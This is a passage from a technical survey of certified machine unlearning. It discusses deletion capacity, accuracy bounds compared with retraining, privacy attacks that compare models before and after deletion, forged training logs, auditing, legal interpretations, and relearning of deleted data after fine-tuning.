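On MNIST, with a network of 4.4 million weights and a strict ε, standard noisy fine-tuning didn't recover the network's accuracy, while the block-wise version kept some of it. Using 2, 4 or 10 blocks made little difference. When the task was to delete a whole CIFAR-10 category, the block-wise model misclassified every image in it, as a retrained model does. It correctly classified 96.2% of the retained images, compared with 100% for retraining, and 83.4% of the test images, compared with 86.1%.

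These results also depend on dropping the initial clipping and replacing 2C₀ in the formulas with an estimate of the actual distance between the two starting models. Clipping to length C₀ allows the models to be up to 2C₀ apart, but models trained with and without the forget set from the same random seed may be much closer. Dolgova and Stich estimate the distance by training ten pairs of models with matching seeds and data order, then taking a high value from the distances they observe.

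The certificate is then only as reliable as the estimate. If all ten pairs stay within some distance, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 26% of further pairs would exceed it. A δ of 0.00001 allows a failure in one case out of 100,000, and ten pairs can't establish a rate anywhere near that low. The guarantee is explicitly conditional on the distance. If later runs show that the estimate was too low, the operator can calculate the larger ε that applies to the existing model without repeating the unlearning.

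## What does a guarantee cost compared with retraining?

Retraining satisfies the (ε, δ) inequality with ε and δ both zero. A certified method offers a weaker guarantee, so it is worth using only if it saves computation or storage without making the model much less accurate. This tradeoff depends mostly on how many examples people ask to delete and how many weights the model has.

### Deletion capacity

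Sekhari and colleagues define a method's deletion capacity as the largest number of examples an operator can delete, whichever ones people choose to withdraw, while keeping the model's expected excess risk at or below 0.01. Excess risk is the model's average loss on new data minus the lowest average loss that any weights could achieve.

Suppose a model is a single number that estimates the average of 1,000 coin flips, 500 of them 1s and 500 0s, and its loss is the squared error. Before any deletion, the estimate is 0.5, the correct value for a fair coin. If 166 people who each contributed a 1 withdraw, the average of the rest is 334/834, or about 0.40, and the excess risk is just under 0.01. One more such deletion would push it over the limit of 0.01. Retraining would give the same average, so even exact unlearning has a limited capacity. Sekhari and colleagues prove that for some losses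 no method can delete more than a certain fraction of the data, even with access to every retained example.

Certified methods have a lower capacity because they add noise, and the total length of the noise grows with √d, where d is the number of weights. Differentially private training has to hide everything that m deletions could change, which moves the minimum by a distance proportional to m/n, where n is the number of training examples. The Newton step of Sekhari and colleagues first corrects the weights and then hides only the remaining error, which is proportional to (m/n)². If 1% of the data goes, these quantities are 0.01 and 0.0001. Keeping the noise below a fixed length gives, apart from constants,

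private training: m = nε / √(d × log(1/δ))

one Newton step: m = n√ε / (d × log(1/δ))^(1/4).

With a million examples, 10,000 weights, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, private training allows about 2,900 deletions and the Newton step about 54,000. Tightening the guarantee to ε = 0.1 reduces private training's limit about tenfold, to 290, and the Newton step's about threefold, to 17,000.

Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, prove that the private rate is the best possible for methods that store nothing about the training data except the model. They also show that halving the limit on excess risk halves the number of deletions allowed for general convex losses, but reduces it by only about 30% for strongly convex losses.

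The Newton step has a higher capacity but needs more storage. It uses the curvature of the loss at the original weights, which is a table of d² numbers for d weights. A model with 10,000 weights needs 100 million numbers, and one with a million weights needs a trillion. Once the operator has this table, they can process a deletion without the retained data, in time that doesn't depend on n. Huang and Canonne object that stored statistics can leak in a data breach. But Radić and colleagues' lower bounds for forget-only methods show that an operator can't always avoid storing something extra.

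### The best accuracy any method can reach

Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, compare these methods with retraining. Their losses have a curvature between μ and β in every direction, with μ above zero. They allow the unlearner unlimited storage and computation, and prove that the lowest achievable excess risk is, apart from factors that depend on the loss,

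1/n + (m/n)² × e^(−2ε/(d+2)).

The first term is the ordinary error from learning on a finite sample, and the second is the extra error from deletion. The table gives the rates of several methods and their values in millionths for a million examples, 100 weights, ε = 1 and δ = 0. The rates omit constants, so only large differences between rows are meaningful.

| Method | Excess risk | 1,000 deletions | 10,000 deletions |
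|---|---|---|---|
| Private training | 1/n + d²m²/(ε²n²) | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| One Newton step | 1/n + (m/n)² + d²m⁴/(ε²n⁴) | 2.01 | 201 |
| Retraining | 1/n + (m/n)² | 2.00 | 101 |
| Best possible | 1/n + (m/n)² × e^(−2ε/(d+2)) | 1.98 | 99 |

Retraining's rate doesn't depend on d, the number of weights in the model. With a limit of 0.01 on excess risk, its deletion capacity is about a tenth of the data. The Newton step therefore beats private training on accuracy, but its only advantage over retraining is that it needs less computation and storage.

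An unlearning method can be more accurate than retraining because the forget set usually contains true information about the world, which retraining discards. In the coin example, retraining changed the estimate from the correct value of 0.5 to 0.40. A method with a looser certificate can keep some of the forget set's information.

The algorithm of Regehr and colleagues chooses at random between two regions. It usually returns a point from a small region around the original model, and otherwise one from a wide region around the retrained model, large enough to contain every original model that a permitted request could have started from. On an empty request, it uses the same wide region, but the small region is around the model it received. With two weights and ε = 4, it draws from the region around the original model about 91% of the time. This satisfies the certificate, which mostly shows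 how weak the guarantee is when ε is large and the model has few weights.

The advantage over retraining disappears as the number of weights grows. For 10,000 weights and ε = 1, the factor e^(−2ε/(d+2)) is 0.9998. Reducing it to 0.5 would require an ε of nearly 3,500, which is too large for the certificate to rule anything out. Under this theory, then, retraining a model of realistic size is already about as accurate as any method with a useful certificate can be. The new algorithm is useful as a benchmark, but it doesn't save computation, because it has to find both the original and the retrained minimum.

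The lower bound comes from datasets that become identical after a deletion. The argument uses many populations in which most examples are zero and a small share all point in one direction, which differs between populations. A deletion request can almost always remove every non-zero example, leaving only zeros in each case. The certificate then requires the unlearner to behave similarly in all of these cases, so it can't be accurate in each of them unless ε is large. The number of well-separated directions grows exponentially with d, so ε has to be comparable to d before it helps. Allowing a positive δ doesn't help, at least up to 1/5, although it often improves accuracy considerably in private training.

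The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of the condition number, κ = β/μ, which is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. If κ is 100, the best possible excess risk could be anywhere within a hundredfold range. For estimating an average, κ is 1 and the bounds agree up to constants. Retraining's upper bound also contains κ, so closing the gap might change how retraining appears to compare. If the largest curvature is 1 and the only curvature in some direction comes from weight decay of 0.0001, κ is 10,000. In an overparameterized model without weight decay, μ is zero and the theory doesn't apply.

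Regehr and colleagues also corrected an error in the analysis of a method by Allouah and colleagues, which fine-tunes the original model on the retained set and adds noise. With enough fine-tuning and little enough noise, the method matches retraining's rate. The saving in computation is only logarithmic, because gradient descent shrinks the distance to the minimum by a constant factor at each step. In the example used for Neel and colleagues' method, that factor was 0.82 and the original model started 0.002 from the new minimum. Getting within 0.0001 of the minimum takes 15 steps from there and 46 from a distance of 1.

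### A certificate for every starting model

Noisy fine-tuning, which clips the updates and adds noise at each step, has a certificate that holds for any starting model. Dolgova and Stich use a thought experiment to argue that such a broad guarantee conflicts with speed:

1. The operator fixes the number of steps, T, in advance. It depends on ε, δ and the training settings but not on the model's weights.
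2. Suppose that T steps from the original model reach 90% accuracy in 99 runs out of 100, and that any way of retraining needs far more than T steps to do as well.
3. Now start the same procedure from random weights. Because the certificate covers any two starting models, the probability of missing 90% accuracy is at most e^ε × 1% + δ. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, that is about 2.7%.
4. This second run used only random weights and the retained set, so it is a form of retraining, and it took T steps.
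5. That contradicts the assumption in step 2. Either the procedure doesn't reach good accuracy so reliably, or it isn't much faster than retraining.

The published bound in step 3 has 2δ, but a single δ is enough.

Dolgova and Stich describe the result as a "structural tension" and not a strict impossibility. The run from random weights succeeds at least 97.3% of the time, not 99%, and they acknowledge that for some models this small difference could correspond to a large difference in training time. The bound is also only useful when ε is small. When ε is above about 4.6, e^ε × 1% exceeds 1, so the certificate no longer limits how often the run from random weights fails.

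A certified procedure could still be faster than an operator's usual training run if it were a better way to train. But then the operator could start it from random weights, get nearly the same accuracy, and have exact unlearning for the same amount of computation. This is a serious difficulty for noisy fine-tuning with a small ε. Koloskova and colleagues measured savings of up to half on CIFAR-10, and running the same procedure from random weights would test whether the original model contributed anything to them.

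### Using knowledge of the training

The argument doesn't apply to a certificate that covers only models the original training could have produced. For example, the proof for Neel and colleagues' method relies on the original model being close to the minimum of the retained loss, and random weights usually aren't. The Newton steps of Guo and colleagues and of Sekhari and colleagues rely on the same condition. Benarroch and colleagues record each example's influence during training.

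Dolgova and Stich avoid the problem in deep networks by basing the noise on an estimated distance between the original and retrained models. For strongly convex losses, this distance has a proven upper bound. Each training step multiplies the distance between the two runs by at most 1 − ημ, where η is the learning rate and μ is the strong convexity constant. If the runs used different batches, the step also adds at most 2ηL, where L is an upper bound on the length of the gradients. With η and μ both 0.1, less than 1% of any difference remains 500 steps later. No comparable formula covers every deep network, so their experiments use measured distances.

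Block-wise noisy fine-tuning removed a CIFAR-10 category in 0.85 minutes, compared with 46.37 minutes for retraining, but the estimate used to calibrate it required 20 training runs. If each run took as long as retraining, calibration would take more than 15 hours, and the method would save time overall only after about 20 requests. A substantially different kind of request would need a new calibration.

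For strongly convex losses, a certified method can be more accurate than retraining when computation is limited. *Variance-Reduced (ε,δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients* (2026) tests this with logistic regression on handwritten digits, giving every method as much computation as ten passes of retraining. Its method, which also uses gradients from the forget set, had the lowest excess risk when the forget set was between 0.1% and 10% of the data. This result is compatible with the bounds of Regehr and colleagues, which apply to retraining that has converged.

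More computation can also bring a certified model closer to the retrained one. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies forget sets that aren't random samples of the training data. Its method was slower than the certified baselines but still faster than retraining. The gap between its F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) and the retrained model's was about a third as large as the baselines' gap.

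### Private training in advance

A model trained with differential privacy needs no update when a deletion request arrives, and the operator needn't store the retained data. But ordinary privacy guarantees cover one example at a time. A guarantee of ε for one example becomes kε for a group of k, so covering 5,000 deletions with a total ε of 1 requires an ε of 0.0002 per example. The standard deviation of the noise must grow at least in proportion to k.

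In Koloskova and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, private training never exceeded 20% accuracy within 50 passes, even with ε relaxed to 50, whereas noisy fine-tuning reached 60% with a stated ε of 1. The difference was smaller on CIFAR-10, where noisy fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy 47% faster than private training.

The CIFAR-100 result may be too harsh on private training. The formula that Koloskova and colleagues give for the noise variance is

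2C²k²/ε² × (log(1.25k/δ) + kε),

where C is the clipping length. Since ε is already the allowance for the whole group, the last term should be ε, not kε. For 5,000 deletions at ε = 50, the printed formula gives a standard deviation about 60 times too large. If the experiment used it, private training could do better than 20%. The general disadvantage would remain, because private training has to prepare for every possible group of deletions, while unlearning has to deal with only one.

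### Speed without a proved bound

Uncertified methods avoid the noise and the assumptions that a proof requires. Dolgova and Stich timed several of them removing a CIFAR-10 category.

| Method | Minutes | Error on the forget set | Accuracy on the retained set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 46.37 | 100% | 100% |
| Naive fine-tuning | 2.60 | 47.43% | 99.96% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.15 | 94.09% | 92.20% |
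| Influence functions | 0.50 | 98.98% | 98.18% |
| SalUn | 2.76 | 100% | 99.81% |
| Block-wise noisy fine-tuning | 0.85 | 100% | 96.18% |

Gradient ascent was about 300 times faster than retraining, and SalUn was about 17 times faster. Neither has a proven bound on how much information about the forget set remains in the model. SalUn's perfect forgetting score here is weak evidence that it forgot the data, because it did so badly in the per-image tests by Xiao and colleagues.

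Block-wise noisy fine-tuning is the only method here, other than retraining, that has a certificate. Once calibrated, it was faster than SalUn, but the tradeoff for the certificate was retained accuracy 3.6 percentage points lower than SalUn's. The published test accuracies don't allow a similar comparison. SalUn's 95.10% presumably excludes the deleted category, because a model that misclassifies every image in one of ten equal categories can't exceed 90% on all ten. Retraining's 86.14% appears to include that category.

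*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) also finds that uncertified methods, including those it proposes, are much faster than retraining for both image classification and image generation. Its proposed methods take slightly longer than the other uncertified methods.

Some uncertified methods come with a theorem about a property other than forgetting. *Learning with Unlearning* (Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang, 2026) divides a network's weights according to how strongly they affect the loss on the retained and forget sets. It resets weights that matter mainly to the forget set, uses gradient ascent on those that matter to both, and then repairs the network on a small sample of retained data. Before each ascent step, it removes the part of the update that lies along the retained gradient, so a sufficiently small step barely changes the loss on that sample.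 This guarantee limits the damage to retained performance, but not how much information about the forget set remains.

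## What does a guarantee leave unprotected?

How tightly an (ε, δ) certificate limits an attacker who sees only the model released after unlearning depends on ε. Suppose an attacker thinks it equally likely that the operator trained a model on a certain scan and then unlearned it, or that the model came from the reference procedure, which never used the scan. If δ is negligible, no observation is more than e^ε times as likely in one case as in the other. The attacker's odds can therefore rise from 1:1 to at most e^ε:1, and the best possible guess is right at most

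e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

of the time.

The limit is looser for an attacker who knows that the operator deleted something and wants to know which of two candidate forget sets it was. Both unlearned models are close to the same reference, but they can differ from it in opposite directions. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) proves that when δ is zero, the probabilities of any outcome in the two cases differ by a factor of at most e^(2ε). The table shows both limits for an attacker who starts with even odds, and how much a 1% suspicion that the operator used the scan can grow.

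| ε | Best guess: used or not | Best guess: which of two sets | Highest belief, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 55.0% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 88.1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 99.8% | 16.9% |
| 6.6 | 99.9% | almost 100% | 88.1% |
| 50 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

These are limits on the best possible attack, and real attacks usually do worse. Still, the published noise settings for noisy fine-tuning seem to support an ε no lower than 6.6, which rules out very little. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) warns that companies might adopt methods with parameters this weak and gloss over them in public, and recommends that any public promise of deletion state its parameters.

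### What the reference allows

The certificate guarantees that the unlearned model resembles the output of a reference procedure, which may be nothing like a retrained model. In the empty-request form that Koloskova and colleagues mostly use, the reference output comes from running the same unlearning procedure on the retrained model. A procedure that adds enough noise to ruin both models is therefore still certified.

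In the three-weight example, retraining always gives exactly (1, 1, 0). A procedure that adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to every weight hides the forget example, because an attacker could hardly tell whether the noise was added to the retrained weights or to the original ones, (2/3, 4/3, 2/3). But it doesn't hide that unlearning took place. It practically never returns exactly (1, 1, 0), so anyone could tell its output from a retrained model.

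A procedure that always returns the same untrained model also passes, a loophole that Radić and colleagues close with their usefulness condition. Chourasia and Shah (2022), in *Forget Unlearning*, regard this procedure as useless but still a valid way to delete data, because its output can't depend on the deleted record. In their view, a definition that uses retraining as the reference is faulty because the procedure fails it. Forgetting and usefulness are separate properties, so a value of ε means little to a prospective user unless the model's accuracy is reported with it.

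### Requests that depend on earlier models

Many certificates assume that deletion requests don't depend on any model the operator has released, but real requests will often be adaptive, meaning that they do depend on one. Gupta and colleagues give the example of security researchers who publish an attack that identifies certain people in the training data, and those people then ask for deletion.

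SISA gives exact unlearning for requests fixed in advance, but Gupta and colleagues show that it can fail for adaptive ones. In their counterexample, the training data contain two copies of every point. Each model is a lookup table that stores the labels in its own shard and returns a dummy answer for everything else. The operator splits the data at random into three shards and takes a majority vote. The vote is correct when the two copies land in different shards, which happens about two-thirds of the time.

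Suppose there are 300 pairs, and people delete the 200 or so that the vote gets right. Both copies of each remaining example are in the same shard, so two of the three models weren't trained on it, and the vote is wrong on all of the roughly 100 remaining pairs. Retraining would split the data at random again and get about two-thirds of them right. SISA fails because the random split influenced who asked for deletion and is kept afterwards. Here, no ε gives a valid guarantee if the allowances for failure are below 1/4.

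Gupta and colleagues found the same weakness in SISA with image networks. Networks tend to be overconfident on images they trained on, so an attacker who can query each network can guess which shard contains an image. The attacker then deletes images from only half of the shards. The networks in that half tended to be less accurate than the others afterwards, whereas retraining would favour neither half. Adding a modest amount of noise during training stopped the attack and reduced accuracy only modestly.

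A method avoids this problem if it uses no randomness or draws all of it after the request arrives. Gupta and colleagues place the methods of Sekhari and colleagues and Guo and colleagues in this group, though the second is harder to place because it draws its noise during the original training. Noisy fine-tuning draws its noise after the request, and its certificate holds for any starting model, which should help. However, Koloskova and colleagues describe their definition as supporting a series of non-adaptive requests.

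Other methods can earn an adaptive guarantee if the operator publishes only predictions, with enough noise to hide the method's internal random choices. Each prediction uses up some of that protection, and the operator has to retrain once the number of predictions exceeds

ε² / (8 × ε₁² × log(1/δ)),

where ε₁ is the privacy parameter for one prediction and ε is the total allowed. With ε = 0.5, ε₁ = 0.001 and δ = 0.00001, that is about 2,700 predictions, which a popular service might make in a minute. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem won't give useful parameters in most realistic settings.

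Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, report that definitions limited to non-adaptive requests remain popular. Researchers also often test unlearning on random samples, but people may make requests in response to a model or coordinate with each other, as when members of an authors' guild vote to withdraw all their novels. In their image classification experiments, requests that targeted the images contributing most to accuracy lowered it clearly more than random requests did. Tests that use random deletions may therefore overstate accuracy.

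### When even retraining reveals the deleted record

When deletion requests are adaptive, a record can leak even if the operator retrains perfectly after every deletion. In an example by Chourasia and Shah, the model is the sum of the numbers in a dataset. The dataset is either {−2, −1, 2}, which sums to −1, or {−2, 1, 2}, which sums to 1. If the published sum is negative, everyone with a negative number asks for deletion. Otherwise, everyone with a positive number does.

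The first dataset shrinks to {2} and the second to {−2}. Someone who knows how people react, but saw neither the original sum nor the requests, can tell from the new sum whether the deleted data included −1 or 1. Similarly, if a model exposed one member of a small community and many others in it then withdrew their data, the community's absence from the next model could be a clue that the exposed person belonged to it.

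Chourasia and Shah prove a theorem that extends the example to a series of models. For a suitably designed sequence of requests, someone who sees only the model released after the i-th deletion can identify the deleted record with probability at least 1 − (1/2)^(i−3). At the tenth deletion, this probability is at least 99.2%, even though ε and δ are both zero.

The information here is in the retained set, because other people's decisions put it there. By the definition of Golatkar and colleagues it wouldn't count as residual information, and no edit to the weights could remove it without departing from retraining. The operator can only limit what the earlier models revealed. Chourasia and Shah therefore require differential privacy for the records that stay, and prove that some protection of this kind is necessary. If deletion alone has a divergence of at most ε_d, each release has a privacy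 parameter of ε_p, and a requester sees p earlier releases, the combined bound is

ε_d + p × ε_p.

With ε_d = 0.1, ε_p = 0.05 and ten releases, the total is 0.6. The paper's method achieves this with noisy gradient descent, using the same noise to protect the retained records and erase the deleted ones. The drawback is that the original model must also be private, with the usual loss of accuracy.

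### What the operator keeps between requests

Some methods save time by storing information that the operator never publishes. Chourasia and Shah prove that, for any positive ε, such a method can satisfy the certificate at every release and still reveal a deleted record completely over time, even if all requests are non-adaptive.

With an ε of 0.1, each new model can contain one noisy bit about a record deleted long ago, and that bit can be right 52.5% of the time. Someone who collects 2,000 releases and takes the majority of the bits would then be right about 99% of the time. This can happen because the certificate limits each release separately and the hidden copy of the record is never deleted.

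Chourasia and Shah say that Neel and colleagues' descent method relies on hidden state in the version that keeps its noiseless weights secret. Their theorem proves that a leak is possible, but it does not prove that this method has a serious one, since each later round of descent shrinks any effect a deleted example still has on those weights.

*Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022) addresses both adaptive requests and stored information with a stronger requirement, history independence, under which everything the operator stores must look nearly as it would if the deleted records had never been there. The paper proves that history independence implies adaptive unlearning, with the guarantee weakened from ε to 3ε.

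### Comparing the models before and after

A certificate covers only the new model, but anyone who used the old one may have saved its answers or its weights. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents a membership inference attack that uses the outputs of both models. The attacker trains models on similar data, deletes examples from them, and trains a classifier to recognize how the outputs change. The attacker then queries the two real models about a particular record and applies the classifier to their outputs.

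The attack's success is the probability that it ranks a deleted example above one never used in training, so guessing scores 0.5. On a decision tree that generalized well, an ordinary attack on the original model scored about 0.5, but the attack that used both the original model and the one produced by the deletion scored 0.89. The deletion request therefore exposed a person's record that had been reasonably safe before.

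Publishing the probability of only the most likely category didn't stop the attack. Publishing the predicted label alone, softening the published probabilities, and using differential privacy each did. But publishing only the label may not be enough. The survey *Machine Unlearning: Taxonomy, Metrics, Applications, Challenges, and Prospects* (2024) describes a 2022 attack that needs only labels, because it observes how the two models classify slightly altered copies of the record.

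With access to the weights, an attacker may be able to reconstruct the deleted example itself. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, start from linear regression with weight decay, where

C × (original weights − retrained weights) = α × x.

Here x is the deleted input, α is a single number, and C is the sum of xxᵀ over all the training inputs, plus a term for the weight decay. In the three-weight example, the original weights minus the retrained ones are (−1/3, 1/3, 2/3). With negligible weight decay, the rows of C are (1, 1, 0), (1, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Multiplying C by the weight difference gives (0, 1, 1), which is exactly the forget example's input.

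An attacker wouldn't normally know C, since it depends on the private training data. Bertran and colleagues estimated it from public data of the same kind, and used a feature that always equals 1 to find the right scale. They extended the attack to classifiers and to linear models on top of fixed features. When they tested it on small images, deleting one at a time and retraining fully, the reconstructions closely resembled the deleted images. An ordinary membership attack on a linear model of census data did little better than guessing, so a simple model that seems safe on its own can still expose deleted data if an attacker can compare the versions from before and after the deletion.

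Since the attack works after full retraining, a better approximation to retraining would not prevent it. Deleting many examples at once should make reconstruction harder, because the difference between the models then combines the effects of all of them. However, Chen and colleagues could still detect membership after group deletions. Bertran and colleagues recommend differential privacy, which limits each example's effect on both models.

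Chourasia and Shah exclude comparisons between the old and new models from their threat model because, they argue, the right to be forgotten doesn't cover information published before the request. That may be legally correct, but it does little to protect the person who made the request, because in these attacks the old model reveals little until the operator releases the new one.

### The people who stay

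Koloskova and colleagues describe their guarantee as treating the forget set as private and the retained set as public, so it doesn't protect someone whose scan remains in the training data. *Dual-View Inference Attack*, a 2025 paper, points out that a user who requests deletion can often query the model before and after the deletion, and finds that this access makes it easier to infer which retained examples the operator used.

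Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, tested five unlearning methods, including retraining and SISA. On TinyImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 categories, an ordinary membership attack recognized 72% of retained images before unlearning. After retraining, it recognized 83% or 86% (the paper gives both figures). For the other four methods, the increase was 9 to 15 percentage points. Their own attack, which uses the model's outputs from both before and after unlearning, reached about 95% after retraining.

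The increase after retraining is puzzling, because a model trained from scratch in the same way on slightly less data should, on average, expose its training examples about as much as the original did. Fu and colleagues say that in one experiment they retrained the original model on the reduced dataset, so training may have continued from the original weights. If so, extra passes over the retained images could explain the increase. The percentages also count only retained images, so an attack that simply called more images "members" would seem to improve.

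Fu and colleagues provide better evidence that seeing both models helps an attacker. Their attack sorted images into retained, deleted and never used, a task that penalizes false alarms. After retraining, its F1 score for retained images was 93% on TinyImageNet and 64% on CINIC-10, which has only ten categories. On both datasets it did better than attacking the two models separately. Of the three defences they tried, dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, best balanced privacy and accuracy.

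### Proving that a deletion took place

Even a valid certificate doesn't prove that the operator actually ran the certified procedure. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that inspecting the model can't settle this, because different datasets can lead to the same weights. An operator could leave a model untouched and claim to have retrained it.

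Thudi and colleagues show how an operator might fake evidence that a deleted example was never used. Suppose an auditor asks for a log of the training run, with the batch and the weights at each step, and recalculates the steps. The auditor has to tolerate small errors, because different hardware gives slightly different results. If a batch contains the deleted example, with a gradient of 3, and a retained example, with a gradient of 1, the average is 2. A batch of two retained examples with gradients of 1.5 and 2.5 has the same average, so it changes the weights in the same way. By replacing every batch that used the deleted example, the operator can produce a log in which it never appears, with almost the same weights at every step. Thudi and colleagues call this forging and did it on standard models and datasets.

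Later work disputes how practical forging is. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) recounts a proof by Baluta and colleagues that existing methods can't forge a step with zero error. It argues that forging is a serious threat only if its errors are as small as those from honest recalculation. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) finds that, for linear regression and one-layer networks, the set of data that could serve as a forgery shrinks roughly in proportion to the error an auditor permits.

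These replies defend inspecting a training log, but they don't make it possible to prove deletion from the final weights alone. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) agrees that comparison with a retrained model is generally not auditable, and instead proposes testing whether the model's outputs are statistically independent of the information to be removed.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that an operator can prove only which algorithm they ran, and suggest using verifiable computation, which proves cryptographically that a program ran correctly on specified data. *zkUnlearner* (2025) develops this idea with zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing else about the data. The choice of batches also needs protection, since a dishonest operator could otherwise run the program correctly on a forged sequence of batches.

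Thudi and colleagues' claim that their result invalidates existing approximate methods is too strong for certified methods, because an (ε, δ) certificate already describes a procedure rather than a particular set of weights. The certificate provides no evidence that the operator followed the procedure.

### What an operator can claim

An outside test can prove that a claimed ε is too low, but not that a certificate holds. Sarmasarkar and colleagues divide part of the training data into batches, put a random half of the batches in the forget set, run training and unlearning, and try to identify the forgotten batches from the final model. With 20 batches, there are 184,756 ways to choose ten. If an auditor could name the right ten in half of a very large number of runs, ε would have to be at least 6.1.

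The audit covered image classifiers and models trained on Shakespeare's text. For two certified methods, including the version of noisy fine-tuning that clips the whole model, the lower bounds on ε were very small and didn't contradict the certificates. For uncertified methods, including naive fine-tuning and gradient ascent, the bounds often exceeded 50 or 60. The auditor knew the initial weights and the order of the training data, which is more than most attackers would know, but the two certificates are valid even against an attacker with that knowledge. A low bound doesn't confirm a guarantee, because it can also mean that the auditor's attack was weak.

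The operator of a certified method may claim that no analysis of the new model can reveal more about the forget set than ε and δ allow. The operator should also state the values of ε and δ, the reference procedure, and any assumption the proof needs, such as an estimated distance between models or non-adaptive requests. The operator shouldn't promise that the new model matches a retrained one, or that someone with the old model can't identify the deleted data.

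If an uncertified method passes its tests, the operator can claim only that the attacks tested, on the examples tested, found no more than they would have after retraining. The claim has to be this narrow because a method can come close to retraining on average accuracy but do badly in per-image tests, as SalUn did.

Lower accuracy on the forget set shows only that the model now answers those inputs differently. The change may be smaller or larger than retraining without those examples would produce, and the weights may still contain the examples.

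### Does approximate removal satisfy the law?

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office wrote in draft guidance from 2020, which Gupta and colleagues quote, that erasing someone's data "may not be possible without re-training the model" or deleting it. The draft predates noisy fine-tuning and most other certified methods for deep networks. Under this wording, an operator who relies on approximate removal would have to explain why the model no longer contains the person's data.

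Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues read European law less strictly, arguing that anonymizing personal data satisfies the right to be forgotten. Anonymous data are no longer personal, they reason, so a model needn't match a retrained one. In their method, the operator first trains a model on anonymized data, then fine-tunes it on the original records to recover accuracy. After a deletion request, the operator returns to the model trained on anonymized data and fine-tunes it on only the retained set's original records. The forget set can then influence the result only through its anonymized version. In one variant, the chance of correctly linking an anonymized record to a person is at most 1/k, or 10% if k is 10.

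They also conclude that approximate methods without a formal guarantee fall short of legal compliance. This is an interpretation by computer scientists, not a ruling by a regulator or a court, and their paper proposes a method based on it. They don't say how large k or how small ε must be for the law to treat the remaining information as anonymous.

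## Does later training bring the removed information back?

Training usually continues after a deletion. The operator may repair the model's accuracy, update it with new data, or let customers fine-tune it. If the model then recognizes the deleted examples again, it has relearned them.

Relearning is evidence of residual information when the new training data couldn't have supplied the recovered information. Suppose a language model no longer gives a deleted phone number, but gives it correctly after the operator trains the model on cooking recipes. The recipes don't contain the number, so the number must have come from the weights.

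Most real cases are less clear, because further training can also improve a model's guesses about the deleted data. An image classifier that gets better at recognizing airplanes in general will recognize more of the deleted airplanes too. The unlearned model should therefore be compared with the retrained model after both receive the same further training. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) count unlearning as resistant if the unlearned model does no better on the forget set than the retrained one after this training. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) uses the same comparison for models of knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts.

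The three-weight example shows how relearning can happen. The original weights are (2/3, 4/3, 2/3), and the retrained weights, (1, 1, 0), predict 1 on the forget example. Suppose a removal step subtracts (1, 1, 0) from the original weights. The new weights, (−1/3, 1/3, 2/3), also predict 1 on the forget example, so the removal seems to have worked as well as retraining. But they predict 0 on the retained example, where the target is 2. Fine-tuning on that example adds (1, 1, 0) back, which restores the original weights and the original prediction of 2 on the forget example. The retrained model already fits the retained example, so the same fine-tuning leaves its prediction on the forget example at 1.

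### Fine-tuning on retained images alone

Siddiqui and colleagues found this effect in image classifiers. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and chose a forget set of 500 atypical airplanes, a tenth of that category. If the forget set contained typical or randomly chosen images, a model retrained without them would still recognize nearly all of them, so relearning would be hard to detect. The retrained model recognized slightly less than half of the atypical airplanes.

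They then applied about a dozen unlearning methods and fine-tuned each resulting model for 10 passes over the retained set. Several methods had reduced accuracy on the forget set to around 50%, close to the retrained model's accuracy. Fine-tuning raised it to nearly 100%, although the models had seen no forget images since unlearning. The retrained model's accuracy barely changed. The most vulnerable methods were random labels; SCRUB, which pushes predictions on the forget set away from the original model's; and Circuit Breakers, which does the same to internal activations. The results were similar when the 500 atypical images came from all ten categories.

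A simple membership inference attack had not detected the residual information. It was right 51.6% of the time for SCRUB and 55.0% for Circuit Breakers, compared with 52.2% for the retrained model and 50% for guessing. Fine-tuning on test images, which were new to the model, brought back somewhat less information about the forget set than fine-tuning on retained images did.

Siddiqui and colleagues link vulnerability to the distance in weight space between the original and unlearned models. The vulnerable methods had moved the weights only a little. The researchers also measured accuracy along the straight line between the original model's weights and those of other models. Accuracy collapsed partway to the retrained model, but not on the way to SCRUB's. Distance predicted resistance more reliably than this second measure did.

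They therefore tested methods that move the weights further. One adds Gaussian noise to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retained set. The table compares this method with fine-tuning on the retained set using fairly strong weight decay. "Before" and "after" mean before and after the further training on retained images.

| Method | Unlearning passes | Forget accuracy before | Forget accuracy after | Test accuracy before | Test accuracy after |
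|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| Weight decay | 10 | 94.5% | 99.3% | 92.5% | 93.4% |
| Weight decay | 100 | 41.8% | 66.1% | 88.2% | 92.8% |
| Noise first | 1 | 43.5% | 61.1% | 84.5% | 90.1% |
| Noise first | 100 | 45.8% | 58.6% | 86.0% | 89.6% |

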